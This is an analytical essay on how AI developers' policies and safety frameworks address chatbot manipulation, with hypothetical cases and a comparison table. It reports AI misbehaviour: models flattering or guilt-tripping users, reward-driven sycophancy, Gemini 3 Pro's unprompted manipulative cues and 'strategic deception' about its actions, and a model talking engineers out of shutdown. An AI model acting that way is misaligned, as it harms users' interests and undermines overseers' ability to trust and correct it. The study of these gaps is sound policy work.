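Google has published more about its chatbot's intended behaviour than xAI, Meta or Mistral. It released two documents about Gemini on 25 July 2024 (Axios, *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot — and its users*), after its AI summaries had told people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. One lists outputs to avoid, and the other describes the style Google wants.

Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* has six headings: threats to child safety; dangerous activities; violence and gore; harmful factual inaccuracies; harassment, incitement and discrimination; and sexually explicit material. Nearly every rule begins "Gemini should not generate", so these are rules for the model's conduct. They apply whatever the user wants, although Google makes allowances for educational, documentary, artistic and scientific contexts. None of the headings or the examples under them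 concerns manipulation, flattery or emotional dependence.

Some of the rules nevertheless cover some forms of manipulation. If the bank's savings chatbot were Gemini and it told a customer that the government guaranteed the fund, it would break the rule against inaccuracies that could seriously harm someone's finances. Unlike most of the deception examples in Google's policy for users, this rule doesn't depend on intent, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether a language model can mean to deceive. If the chatbot threatened to freeze her account, it would break the rule against threats. But if it played on her anxiety with true stories, it would break no rule on the list. The same goes for a chatbot that praises every business plan or sounds hurt when the user says goodnight. Even a falsehood, such as a claim to have missed the user all day, is outside the rule against inaccuracies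 if it is unlikely to do significant damage to anyone's health, safety or finances.

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish between harm from the process of influence and harm from its outcome, and this distinction describes the list well. Five of the headings identify objectionable content, and the one on inaccuracies requires a risk of real-world harm. Google can apply such rules to a single answer. It would be much harder to judge from one answer whether a chatbot was making somebody dependent, which may be one reason the list omits dependence.

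Google's style document, *Our approach to the Gemini app*, goes further on opinions. It says Gemini should follow instructions "without conveying a particular opinion or set of beliefs" unless the user asks for one, and should present several views on divisive topics. In Google's examples, a user who asks for arguments that the moon landing was fake should get a warm explanation of why the claim is false, along with some of the popular arguments for it. If a user asks for a letter in favour of lower taxes, Gemini should simply write it.

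These instructions make Gemini less likely to push users towards a political view, and the moon-landing example is a modest safeguard against sycophancy. Other instructions on the page work in the opposite direction, telling Gemini not to "pass judgment on your point of view" and to be "genuine, curious, warm, and vibrant". Warmth isn't manipulation, and most people prefer it to coldness, but El-Sayed and colleagues count flattery and human-like expressions of feeling among the mechanisms that can contribute to manipulation. Google doesn't indicate on this page where warmth should stop. Anthropic also wants Claude to be warm, but has an explicit rule against encouraging reliance that doesn't serve the user.

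Google can't have overlooked the issue. Its researchers produced the definition of manipulation used here, and Akbulut and colleagues tested a Gemini model against it. The style document refers readers to a long Google paper on the ethics of AI assistants, which has chapters on influence and on the relationships people form with them. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes a forum at Google DeepMind that approves model launches, and monitoring after launch for "misuse of our consumer products" and for ways to improve the models. Szczepanski's *Gemini* (2026) compares Google's responsible-AI report of February 2026 with Claude's new constitution and calls Google's approach procedural. Google identifies the forum that reviews a model but doesn't explain what influence on a user the forum would consider unacceptable.

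Google's broader rules cover harmful falsehoods, threats and unrequested opinions. The company may well have an unpublished rule for other forms of manipulation, given its research and reviews, but a developer can test for a behaviour without having decided how much of it is acceptable. Google calls the list "a narrow set of policy guidelines", which suggests that it kept the list short on purpose.

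### xAI

xAI has published Grok's system prompts since May 2025, when it began doing so after an unauthorised change to one of them. A published prompt has an advantage over every other document discussed here, because it is the instruction itself. A reader of Google's guidelines has to trust that somebody turned them into training data or filters. A reader of a system prompt sees the words that the model received, provided that the company keeps the public copy up to date.

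Grok's prompt may not contain all of the model's conduct rules, though, because it supplements training and can omit what xAI taught Grok earlier about flattery or pressure. A prompt also gives no reasons for its instructions and seldom explains how to resolve conflicts between them.

The prompts that xAI published in 2025 included an instruction for Grok to look for sources representing all sides when asked about current events or contested claims. Like Google's instructions on balance, this rule concerns the quality of the information the model gives people. It would discourage Grok from misleading a user about the evidence on a tax policy, but it does not obviously apply to a companion character that makes someone feel guilty for leaving.

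xAI also releases model cards. The one for Grok 4, from August 2025, reported tests for dishonesty and sycophancy. By measuring these tendencies the company implied that it regarded them as faults. A test score is still different from a rule, since it doesn't commit xAI to any particular level or tell users what to expect from the next model.

None of this proves that xAI has no rule on manipulation. McMullan and Frazier left the prompts out of their count, but that doesn't show what xAI tells the people who train Grok. The evidence supports a broader rule about accuracy and balance, and anything beyond that is either unwritten or unpublished. Another possible explanation is that xAI leaves the matter to its business customers and individual users, whom its contracts hold responsible. But these contracts assign blame after something has gone wrong and don't give either group a standard for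 how Grok should behave.

### Meta

Meta is the clearest case of a developer that had rules for its chatbots but did not publish them. In August 2025 Reuters obtained "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour when building and training Meta's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, which permitted chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them, but declined to release the revised version.

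The document shows that Meta had very detailed conduct rules, with sample prompts and acceptable and unacceptable answers, much as OpenAI has. The rules mainly set limits on what a chatbot could produce, and the document stated that permitted answers were not necessarily ideal or even preferable.

The Meta standards that Reuters reported on contained no general requirement that information be accurate. One example allowed a chatbot to tell a person that advanced colon cancer is typically treated with healing crystals, an answer that Google's rule on harmful inaccuracies would forbid. So one cannot assume that a general rule of honesty filled the gap in Meta's case, at least in the version Reuters saw. Meta did not answer when Reuters asked why it let chatbots claim to be real people.

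This evidence is more than a year old and comes from a news organization's account of a document that few outsiders have read in full. Meta has since introduced the Muse models, and its standards may have changed with them. Public disclosure has increased little. Wan and colleagues found that Meta had stated permitted and prohibited behaviours for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

Meta had unpublished rules for its own assistant, and it is unknown whether they included one on manipulation. For Llama, Meta leaves much of this to deployers, who must tell their users about any known dangers of the system they have built. Meta cannot control the system prompt that someone gives a downloaded model, but it could still publish how it trained the model to behave, as it did with Llama 2.

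### Mistral

Mistral's nearest equivalent to a conduct rule is a principle at the top of its policy for users: "we believe technology should be as neutral as possible". Mistral does not define "neutral". The word could mean that the model should take no side in disputes, as Google asks of Gemini, or that the technology is a tool and its user decides what it is for. The next principle favours the second reading, since Mistral wants to minimize abuse while trusting people to "define and use" controls suited to their own priorities.

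Neither reading gives much protection against manipulation. A chatbot can refuse to favour any political party and still flatter its user. A chatbot that exploits a person's weaknesses is arguably not neutral towards that person, but readers can't tell from the word "neutral" alone whether Mistral would agree. Neutrality also gives engineers little to test as a principle for how the company builds its services.

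The rest of the policy addresses users even where a rule for the model would seem more natural. Mistral forbids people to use its products "to provide professional advice without proper qualification", including medical diagnoses and health guidance. That rule suits a case where an unqualified person runs a health clinic using Le Chat's answers. But when someone asks about their own back pain, Le Chat is the one giving advice, and the clause doesn't limit how confident or alarming its answer may be.

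Outside assessments add little. Wan and colleagues gave Mistral no points for disclosing its models' behaviour, and neither McMullan and Frazier nor the Future of Life Institute listed it among the companies they examined. The best-supported explanation is that Mistral leaves the matter to users and deployers, as its second principle suggests. Mistral may still have an unpublished rule for Le Chat, which it deploys itself and for which it must have written some instructions to the model.

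Mistral leaves almost all decisions about how its downloadable models behave to the companies that deploy them. A company that runs a companion app on its own servers with a Mistral model writes the system prompt and can retrain the model. Mistral's policy doesn't apply there, so any published standard for how the app treats a lonely subscriber would have to come from that company.

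## Rules that depend on intent, tested on five cases

If a developer has published no conduct rule, its use policy is the only public text that might apply when a chatbot manipulates its user. Three of these policies probably don't apply, because they depend on a person's intent. The relevant words are Google's "in order to deceive", Meta's "intentionally" and, in its rule on misinformation, Mistral's "deliberately". When a model misleads its user without being asked to, no person has the intent these words describe.

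### What the intent words do

Google has good reasons to ask about intent. Without that condition, its rules might prohibit things people do without trying to fool anyone, such as a comedian having Gemini write a speech in a dead politician's voice, or a woman passing on a wrong answer about a herbal cure because she believes it.

Mistral's wording shows how hard it is to apply such a condition to a model. Its list covers content that is "deliberately misleading, false, or intended to deceive others". If "false" is read on its own, anyone who gets a wrong answer from Le Chat has broken the rule by using it to generate false content. Mistral can hardly mean that, so the falsehood presumably has to be deliberate too. But when Le Chat invents a statistic in reply to an honest question, the user hasn't deliberately done anything wrong.

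Meta's policy for Llama 4 raises the same difficulty for businesses. One of its examples of intentional deception is presenting the model's output as human-made. An insurer breaks this rule if its system prompt tells a Llama-based assistant to pose as a man called Sam. If the assistant claims to be human without any such instruction, perhaps because people wrote most of the text it was trained on, the insurer hasn't intended to deceive anyone. The insurer's intent is less clear if it leaves the assistant running after customers complain. Users also promise not to "allow others to use" Llama 4 for deception, but it isn't clear that "others" includes the model itself.

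Some clauses have no intent word, including Google's ban on "frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions", Mistral's ban on misrepresenting facts, most of xAI's rules, and OpenAI's rule on manipulation. They differ less from rules that mention intent than their wording suggests. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports broad agreement that deceivers intend to cause a belief they think is false. On that view, a ban on deceiving people is already a ban on doing it intentionally. OpenAI doesn't allow its services "to be used to manipulate or deceive people", which also suggests a user with an aim.

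A more basic obstacle is that the rules address users rather than models. Google's restrictions apply to "your interactions" with its AI, and xAI's to "anyone using our Service". Mistral's policy covers "all content generated" through its products, but its prohibitions are addressed to "you". If Google deleted "in order to deceive" from every clause, the woman with the herbal cure might be in breach, but Gemini still wouldn't be, because it never agreed to the policy.

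A developer could turn the use rule into a conduct rule and forbid the model to deceive or manipulate anyone deliberately. Someone would then have to decide whether a model does anything deliberately. Regulators face a version of this problem with trading algorithms. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but need not be in the United Kingdom.

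### Can something without intentions manipulate?

Iago, who tricks Othello into murdering his wife, is a classic manipulator, and he knows what he is doing. Many philosophers have built their accounts of manipulation around people like him. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which works in ways people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) adds that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in a person's decision-making. One version of their definition includes the word "intentionally", and targeting a weakness also seems to require intent.

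The main objection to this view is that people often manipulate each other openly. According to the March 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are common examples, and the target will almost certainly notice them. Some philosophers reply that manipulation can be visible as long as the intention behind it is hidden, or at least deniable. This reply works for Iago, who pretends to be Othello's friend, but not for a teenager who nags for a new phone, since the parent knows what the teenager wants.

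In 1996 Robert Noggle defined manipulative action as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and people should pay most attention to what matters most for their choice. The bank's chatbot fits this definition well, because its true stories draw the customer's attention to one remote danger and away from the fund's fees.

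This account also has trouble with nagging, which may wear a person down without distorting their beliefs or feelings. Noggle replies in a 2025 book that manipulation works by inducing mistakes of any kind, including acting against one's own better judgement. A parent who thinks the phone is a bad idea but buys it to stop the nagging has made that sort of mistake. It remains disputed whether manipulative pressure always works this way.

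In Noggle's early version, the manipulator has to regard the belief or feeling as faulty, whereas other philosophers hold that it need only be faulty in fact. The difference matters a lot for a chatbot. An investigator could show that the bank customer's fear was out of proportion to her savings, but it would be much harder to show that the chatbot regarded it that way.

Even among humans, manipulation may require less intention than Iago's. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who buys extravagant presents for relatives she thinks neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, though Joan does not consciously intend this. If the lack of conscious intention means that Joan is not manipulating them, the same would apply to young children and people with certain personality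 disorders, whose behaviour people readily call manipulative.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are negligent about whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. A good adviser chooses words that help people see why they should do something, while a manipulator chooses words because they work, whether or not they reveal any reasons. On this view, a person can manipulate someone without meaning any harm.

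"Careless" seems a poor description of Iago, who plans everything. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk accepts that the word misled readers and now speaks of indifference instead. Iago carefully chooses what will work on Othello but is indifferent to whether it gives Othello a good reason.

It is less obvious that software can be indifferent if it cannot intend. The wind also influences people without caring about their reasons, and nobody thinks it manipulates them. Klenk answers this in *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* by considering only influence that isn't accidental, and by explaining a system's influence by what the system optimises for. The wind optimises for nothing, but a recommender system that shows people enraging videos because rage keeps them watching influences them for a reason, even if nobody chose that result.

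The indifference view could still cover too much. A candidate who dresses up for an interview wants to make an impression and isn't offering evidence of anything. A chatbot's friendly tone looks similar if developers kept it because users rated it highly. Another philosopher, Shlomo Cohen, accepts results like these and argues that manipulation isn't even typically bad, because so much of it only smooths social life. His position is consistent, but a developer who adopted it would have to specify which kinds of manipulation the model should avoid instead of banning it all.

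Carroll and colleagues wrote about AI systems from the start. They offer incentives, intent, covertness and harm as four features that a definition of manipulation could draw on, rather than proposing a single definition.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. A diagram can represent this with arrows from the system's actions to their effects and then to its reward. If one of those paths goes through a change in the user, the system has an incentive to cause that change. It may never act on the incentive, for instance because it had too little training. Longer horizons give it more opportunities to influence people, since a long series of recommendations might make someone addicted even though no single one can.

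*Intent*, in their sense, does not require consciousness. A system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They review one proposal that tests for intent by changing the situation and seeing whether the system adapts. If it finds a new way to keep its influence over a person when the old way stops working, the influence is probably not a side effect. Another proposal sets four conditions: the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause that result, and benefited from it.

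*Covertness* is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. *Harm* is the hardest of the four to define neutrally. One approach is to ask whether the person would have been better off without the system's action, which requires judging what would have happened otherwise and which changes are bad. Treating all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid those judgements, but a maths tutor that chooses exercises to change what students believe about fractions would then count as manipulative.

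Intent is hard to use in a definition of manipulation. Researchers have no agreed way to measure it, and a model may represent the world so differently from people that its planning wouldn't look like planning to influence anyone. But a definition that leaves intent out would count a system as a manipulator if it happened on a harmful tactic once while trying things at random. Carroll and colleagues concede these problems, but they expect training incentives to cause a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn. Developers can therefore reduce it by changing the incentives, even without a settled definition. Carroll and colleagues also insist that speaking of a system's intent does not absolve its designers.

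Their treatment of covertness is less convincing. They argue that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. But a customer who recognises a guilt trip, resents it and is still free to cancel fits neither description. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies their scheme to European law, treats covertness as a useful proxy that can backfire. Researchers still rely on covertness. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from that user.

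Other philosophers would say that technology manipulates only in a looser sense, or that its influence is "manipulation-like". The choice of label may not matter much to someone drafting a rule. Anne Barnhill argues that in applied ethics it is often more useful to identify the specific feature people object to than to agree on a definition. Akbulut and colleagues at Google took a similar approach. Although their definition includes the word "deliberately", they counted manipulative cues in the model's messages, including when the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to use such cues. A developer could likewise write a conduct rule that names tactics such as false urgency and leaves open whether the model intends anything by them.

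### Who breaks which rule

Five cases test how much the existing rules cover. A user asks a model for a scam message. A shop uses its system prompt to make a chatbot guilt-trip customers who want to cancel. A model flatters someone into a bad investment because its training rewarded approval. A developer's own prompt promotes a political claim. Someone retrains an open-weight model to pressure its users. The table shows how the current published rules apply to each case. For Meta's use rules, it assumes the model is Llama 4.

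| Case | Google | Meta | xAI | Mistral | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam message | User breaches ban on scams | User breaches ban on fraud | User breaches ban on scamming | User breaches ban on scams | User breaches ban on scams |
| Guilt about cancelling, using true statements | No clear breach | No clear breach | No clear breach | No clear breach | Shop breaches ban on manipulation |
| Flattery into a bad investment | Model breaches output guidelines only if it states a harmful falsehood | No published rule | No published rule | No published rule | Model falls short of the Model Spec |
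| Developer's political prompt | Google departs from its guidance on opinions | No published rule | Staff breach internal policies; no use rule applies | Mistral arguably departs from its neutrality principle | OpenAI departs from the Model Spec's default of objectivity |
| Open-weight model retrained to pressure users | Outside the use policy | Retrainer probably breaches Llama 4 policy | Outside the use policy | Expressly excluded | Outside the use policy and the Model Spec |

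The scam is the only case that every developer's rules cover. The flattery case is covered least, because no use policy applies to it and only OpenAI has a published conduct rule that clearly does. Some developers' rules cover the other three cases and others' don't, but missing intent is seldom the reason a case isn't covered.

### The scam and the guilt trip

The scam is the case developers wrote these policies for. A user who asks for a text message from a fake bank plainly wants to defraud someone outside the conversation. Every policy names this offence, and those of Google, Mistral and xAI also list phishing. If the scammer runs a downloaded model on their own computer, Meta's Llama 4 policy is the only one of the five that could apply.

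The shop has a purpose as well. Suppose it sells coffee by subscription, and its system prompt tells the chatbot to answer every cancellation with a true story about a real farmer who depends on the orders, and to ask how the customer feels about letting him down. Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral forbid deception in various forms, but the shop hasn't deceived the customer, because the story is true. Their bans on harassment or abuse would cover one sad story only if read very broadly. xAI's policy begins with an instruction to use its service "to be a good human" and not to harm anyone. That is a fair basis for criticizing the shop, but it is hard to enforce.

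But if the chatbot invents the farmer, the shop breaches Google's ban on deceptive actions and Mistral's ban on misrepresenting facts. Meta bans only intentionally misleading others, so the shop breaches that rule if it intended the invention, but might not if it asked only for an emotional appeal and the model made up the farmer.

OpenAI's rule covers the true story too, because it forbids businesses from using its services to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. But OpenAI doesn't define manipulation, and the philosophical accounts disagree about this case. On the hidden-influence view, a guilt trip that the customer can see may not be manipulation. On Noggle's view, it is manipulation if the guilt is out of proportion, and on Klenk's view, it is manipulation because the shop chose the story for its effect on cancellations. Ordinary usage supports Noggle and Klenk here, so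 OpenAI would have good grounds to act against the shop.

The Model Spec gives weight to people's ability to choose for themselves, but developers can alter many of its defaults, so that value alone doesn't settle whether OpenAI's model should obey the shop's prompt. Anthropic's constitution is clearer on this point, since it says that deployers cannot have Claude manipulate users against their interests.

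### The flattering adviser

A retired teacher asks a chatbot whether to put £40,000, most of her savings, into a friend's restaurant. The model tells her that she has a rare instinct for business and that people who hesitate always regret it. She invests, and the restaurant closes within a year. She didn't ask for flattery, no business customer was involved, and the developer didn't want this answer. But the developer trained the model on people's ratings of sample answers, and because people like praise, they rated flattering answers more highly.

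Carroll and colleagues describe how this can happen when a model is trained on human feedback. The training rewards approval, so unless something constrains the model, it has an incentive to win approval by any available means, including manipulation. The researchers suggest that this may be why language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, since a confident tone could persuade raters to approve a false answer. In terms of their diagram, the path runs from the model's answer to the rater's pleasure, then to a high rating, and then to the reward. A developer could weaken that path by having financial experts grade the advice without being told which answers users enjoyed.

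The teacher's case clearly involves an incentive, and its influence is covert if she doesn't know that approval shaped the answer. Establishing intent would take an experiment. If the model stops praising users who dislike praise and finds another way to please them, it is reasonable to describe it as pursuing approval. If it praises everyone alike, it may only be repeating a habit from its training text. Harm depends on what the teacher would have done without the flattery. If she would have invested anyway, the flattery didn't cost her the money, though it still made her decision less well founded.

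This would probably not count as manipulation under an intention-based account unless the experiment showed something like planning. It would count under Klenk's account, since the model gives the praise because it pleased raters, not because it gave the teacher a reason to invest. No use policy applies to the model, but if one did, the choice between these accounts would matter.

The closest clauses would put the teacher in the wrong. Mistral's rule against unqualified professional advice addresses a person who advises others. xAI's policy also covers people who receive advice. Its example of operating in a regulated industry without following the rules includes using the service "to provide or receive advice about securities" or other financial products, because xAI is not a registered investment adviser. The clause shouldn't apply to a retired teacher, who isn't operating in a regulated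 industry, but if it applied to anyone in the conversation, it would be to her, as the person who received the bad advice.

Conduct rules work better here because they don't require finding someone who intended to manipulate. Google's guidelines for Gemini would cover a false statement that restaurants rarely fail, since it could seriously harm the teacher's finances, but telling her that she has a rare instinct for business is hardly a factual claim. OpenAI's Model Spec covers more of the case. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI explains honesty as being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about, and care as paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected. An answer that ignored how much of her savings the teacher was risking would fail both tests, whether or not the model had intended anything.

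### Grok and the political prompt

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim about the killing of white people there, in replies to X users who had asked about other things. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) includes the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. The replies continued for a few hours.

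xAI explained afterwards that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok's reply bot at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its "internal policies and core values". The company also said that the change had circumvented its review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), and promised further checks on what employees could alter. It did not say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted. xAI had given the same kind of explanation for an incident in February, The Decoder (2025) reported.

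If xAI's account is right, someone deliberately bypassed a review to make Grok repeat a political message, so limiting a rule to intentional manipulation would not have excluded this case. xAI's use policy didn't apply because it binds the people who use Grok, and the person who edited the prompt was acting from inside xAI. xAI cited its internal policies instead, so it evidently had some rule about what staff could put in the prompt.

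Outsiders can't tell whether that rule forbids anyone at xAI to make Grok take a set position on a political topic or only forbids doing so without approval. Under the second reading, the same instruction would have been acceptable if a manager had approved it, even though users on X would have received identical messages.

The incident was also a poor attempt at hidden influence, because a baseball fan who gets a reply about South Africa notices at once. A more competent attempt would have changed only the answers to people who asked about South African politics, and it could have lasted for months. xAI later decided to publish its prompts, which makes such a change easier to spot if the published copy is the one in use.

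Political prompts can also have unintended effects. In July 2025 Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from its prompt. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and that the changes to Grok's prompt appeared to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content. If the July result was an accident, a rule based on the developer's intention would treat it very differently from the May incident, while a rule about what Grok may tell people would treat the two alike.

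Other developers have published statements that outsiders could use to judge a prompt like the one in May: Google's guidance on opinions, OpenAI's default of objectivity, and Mistral's vague promise to build neutral services. The companies can rewrite these statements, but a journalist could quote them back to the companies. Meta has published nothing similar for its assistant.

### The retrained companion

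In the last case, a man downloads an open-weight model and trains it further on thousands of conversations in which one person pressures another. He then sells it as a companion. When subscribers say they want to leave, it tells them that nobody else will put up with them.

The man's intention is obvious, but most of the policies don't apply. Google, xAI and OpenAI limit theirs to their own services, and Mistral excludes its open-source models. The Model Spec doesn't apply either, because OpenAI wrote it for the models that power its own products. A particular model's licence may add other terms, and consumer law may apply to his business.

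Llama 4 is the only model in the comparison for which retraining falls under the same rules as ordinary use. Under Meta's policy for it, the man has probably breached the ban on facilitating abuse or bullying. He may also have breached the ban on removing safety measures, if his training removed the model's tendency to refuse to talk to people this way. He also has to disclose "known dangers" to his subscribers, including this one, which he knows about because he built it. If he had chosen Meta's newer Muse Glimmer, the Apache licence would have imposed none of these requirements.

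A small change to the story makes the Llama rules much weaker. Suppose the man never thought about pressure and trained the companion only to keep people subscribed. In training, the model learned to insult lonely people because this made them stay. Baron would call this manipulation if the man was reckless about how the companion kept its customers, and Klenk would call it manipulation because the companion's words served only to keep them. Under Meta's policy, however, the man hasn't intentionally misled anyone, and if he never reads the conversations, he has no known danger to disclose.

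## Why safety frameworks class manipulation as misuse

A developer can also test a model for manipulation before release and hold it back if the results are bad. In their frontier safety frameworks, developers promise to do this for severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, lists twelve developers with a framework, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI but not Mistral.

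Google and xAI both assess the risk of manipulation and treat it as misuse, meaning harm caused by a person using the model for a harmful purpose. That definition covers scammers and propagandists, but not a chatbot that learned in training to flatter users and then flatters a retired teacher into a bad investment, because nobody is misusing it.

### How Google's framework works

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) is built around critical capability levels, the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm if Google took no precautions. To set a level, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to a particular kind of severe harm, then works out the minimum capabilities the model would need to do so.

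Google assesses each new frontier model against these levels before its first general release, and reassesses later versions if their abilities have grown significantly. It sets an alert threshold a little below each level to give itself time to prepare. If a model crosses the alert threshold, Google studies it more closely and prepares a response plan. If a model reaches the level itself, Google must write a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable, and an internal governance body must approve it before release. Under the framework, a model that reaches none of the levels is acceptable for release.

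Google leaves itself a lot of room for judgement. For example, it may consider whether other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk.

The levels come in two groups. The misuse group covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The other group covers misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend) and models that can speed up or automate AI research.

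### Manipulation in versions 3.0 and 3.1

Google introduced the level for manipulation in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, on 22 September 2025. A model reaches it if its manipulative abilities are enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts that Google has identified. The change must happen during people's interactions with the model, and it must be reasonable to expect severe harm beyond what would occur without generative AI. Google calls the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

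Version 3.1 kept this definition word for word and raised the recommended security from level 2 to "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google again says it doesn't recommend a higher level because harm from manipulation develops slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. These security measures stop people from stealing or tampering with the model, but they don't affect what Gemini tells a user in Google's own app.

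Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which cover harm that is significant but not severe. Google set one for weapons and one for a model's stealth and awareness of its situation, but none for manipulation. A chatbot that led thousands of people into poor financial decisions might therefore reach no level if Google judged the total harm less than severe.

### A threshold without a manipulator

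In a footnote, Google defines misuse risk as the risk of "threat actors" using a model's critical capabilities to cause harm. The levels for weapons and cyberattacks fit this definition because both describe a model helping someone else attack. A model reaches the weapons level by giving "low to medium resourced actors" a significant advantage, and the cyber level by giving enough help with high-impact attacks.

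The test for the manipulation level does not mention a person using the model to manipulate others. It describes a model that changes the beliefs and behaviour of the people who interact with it, and a model that did so because of its training would also fit. The chapter heading does imply such a person, as does Google's announcement of the level. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes the level as concerning models that "could be misused" to change beliefs and behaviour.

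A very manipulative model would reach the level whoever or whatever set it off, and Google would have to respond. The omission could be harmless or even helpful in that respect, but the kind of response depends on the chapter. Google's listed safeguards for misuse include extra safety training, monitoring, account moderation, user verification and the detection of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions). The training might help a user whom Gemini was manipulating on its own. Account moderation and user verification wouldn't, because the user has done nothing wrong.

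For misalignment, Google lists audits, limits on what the model can do, and alignment training. It also says it may weigh the model's propensity for harmful behaviour when it judges the remaining risk. The equivalent list for misuse includes the likelihood of attempted misuse instead of the model's propensity. Google does consider propensities when it first identifies risks, but when it decides whether its safeguards against manipulation are good enough, it mainly considers what bad actors might do.

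The misalignment chapter, where a model's own tendencies belong, has never contained a level for manipulation. In version 3.0 it was a one-page sketch, "illustrative only", with two levels for models that could evade human oversight. Version 3.1 merged it with the chapter on AI research and turned the first of those levels into the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches that level when Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. This might cover a model that talked an engineer out of shutting it down, but it wouldn't cover a companion chatbot that made a subscriber feel guilty for logging off, because the subscriber doesn't oversee the model.

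### How Google assesses its models

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the classification affects testing. Google measured efficacy (how much the model changes people) and propensity (how often it uses manipulative tactics).

To measure efficacy, Google recruited 610 people in the UK through an online platform. Some talked to a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them of a set position and a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments on the same topic. Google then compared how much the groups' opinions changed and whether people would sign a petition or donate to a related cause. Gemini 3 Pro had more effect than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results were not near the alert threshold.

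The propensity test used transcripts from the human study and simulated conversations in which another chatbot played a user with a decision to make. In one version, Google told Gemini only to help the user decide, and Gemini 3 Pro still used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor. Google promised to keep monitoring this and to explore ways of reducing it. But it relied primarily on efficacy to decide whether the model had reached the level, because the level "focuses specifically on misuse".

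Google also reported no evidence that the more frequent cues made Gemini more effective. This offers limited reassurance, because every participant in the human study who used a chatbot talked to one instructed to persuade them. The study therefore couldn't show how the cues affect people when Gemini produces them unprompted. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) likewise describes Google's larger study with human participants as simulated misuse.

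Another limit, which Google acknowledges in the Gemini 3 Pro report, is that the framework excludes process harm by design. Google took its account of the possible harms from El-Sayed and colleagues, who separate process harm from outcome harm, and it explains that the framework deals with outcomes because the framework is about capabilities.

According to the report's pages on misalignment, outside testers checked, among other things, whether Gemini 3 Pro would deceive a user or developer about actions it had taken. They found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts accepted that this could affect "user experience" in rare situations, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at stealth and at understanding its own situation. Their judgement about severe harm is reasonable, but the framework had no level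 at which deceiving a user would count in itself.

Google kept the same arrangement for its newest models. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses harmful manipulation under misuse, beside weapons and cyberattacks. It describes the threat models, testing by outside groups, and the assessment against the critical level, which runs to about eleven pages, more than for either weapons or cyberattacks. However, the chapter on misuse safeguards has sections on weapons and cyberattacks but none on manipulation.

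The Gemini 4 report also contains an alignment assessment, in the chapter on loss of control. One part covers specification gaming (meeting the letter of a task while missing its purpose), cheating and overreach, which are mostly faults in how a model does its work. Flattery could arguably count as specification gaming if the model had learned to earn approval instead of giving good advice. But even an alignment assessment that measured flattery directly would have no critical or tracked level of manipulation to compare the result with, because version 3.1 sets these levels only in the misuse chapter.

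### xAI's two places for influence

The framework xAI (2025) adopted on 30 December 2025 covered malicious use and loss of control but had no separate category for manipulation. xAI (2026) added one in the version of 30 June. Its definition closely follows Google's, describing models with high manipulative capabilities "potentially being misused" in ways that could cause large-scale harm. xAI says it took the terminology from the EU's code of practice. The new version has a separate subsection for each of the other three risks, explaining how xAI addresses it, but no such subsection for manipulation.

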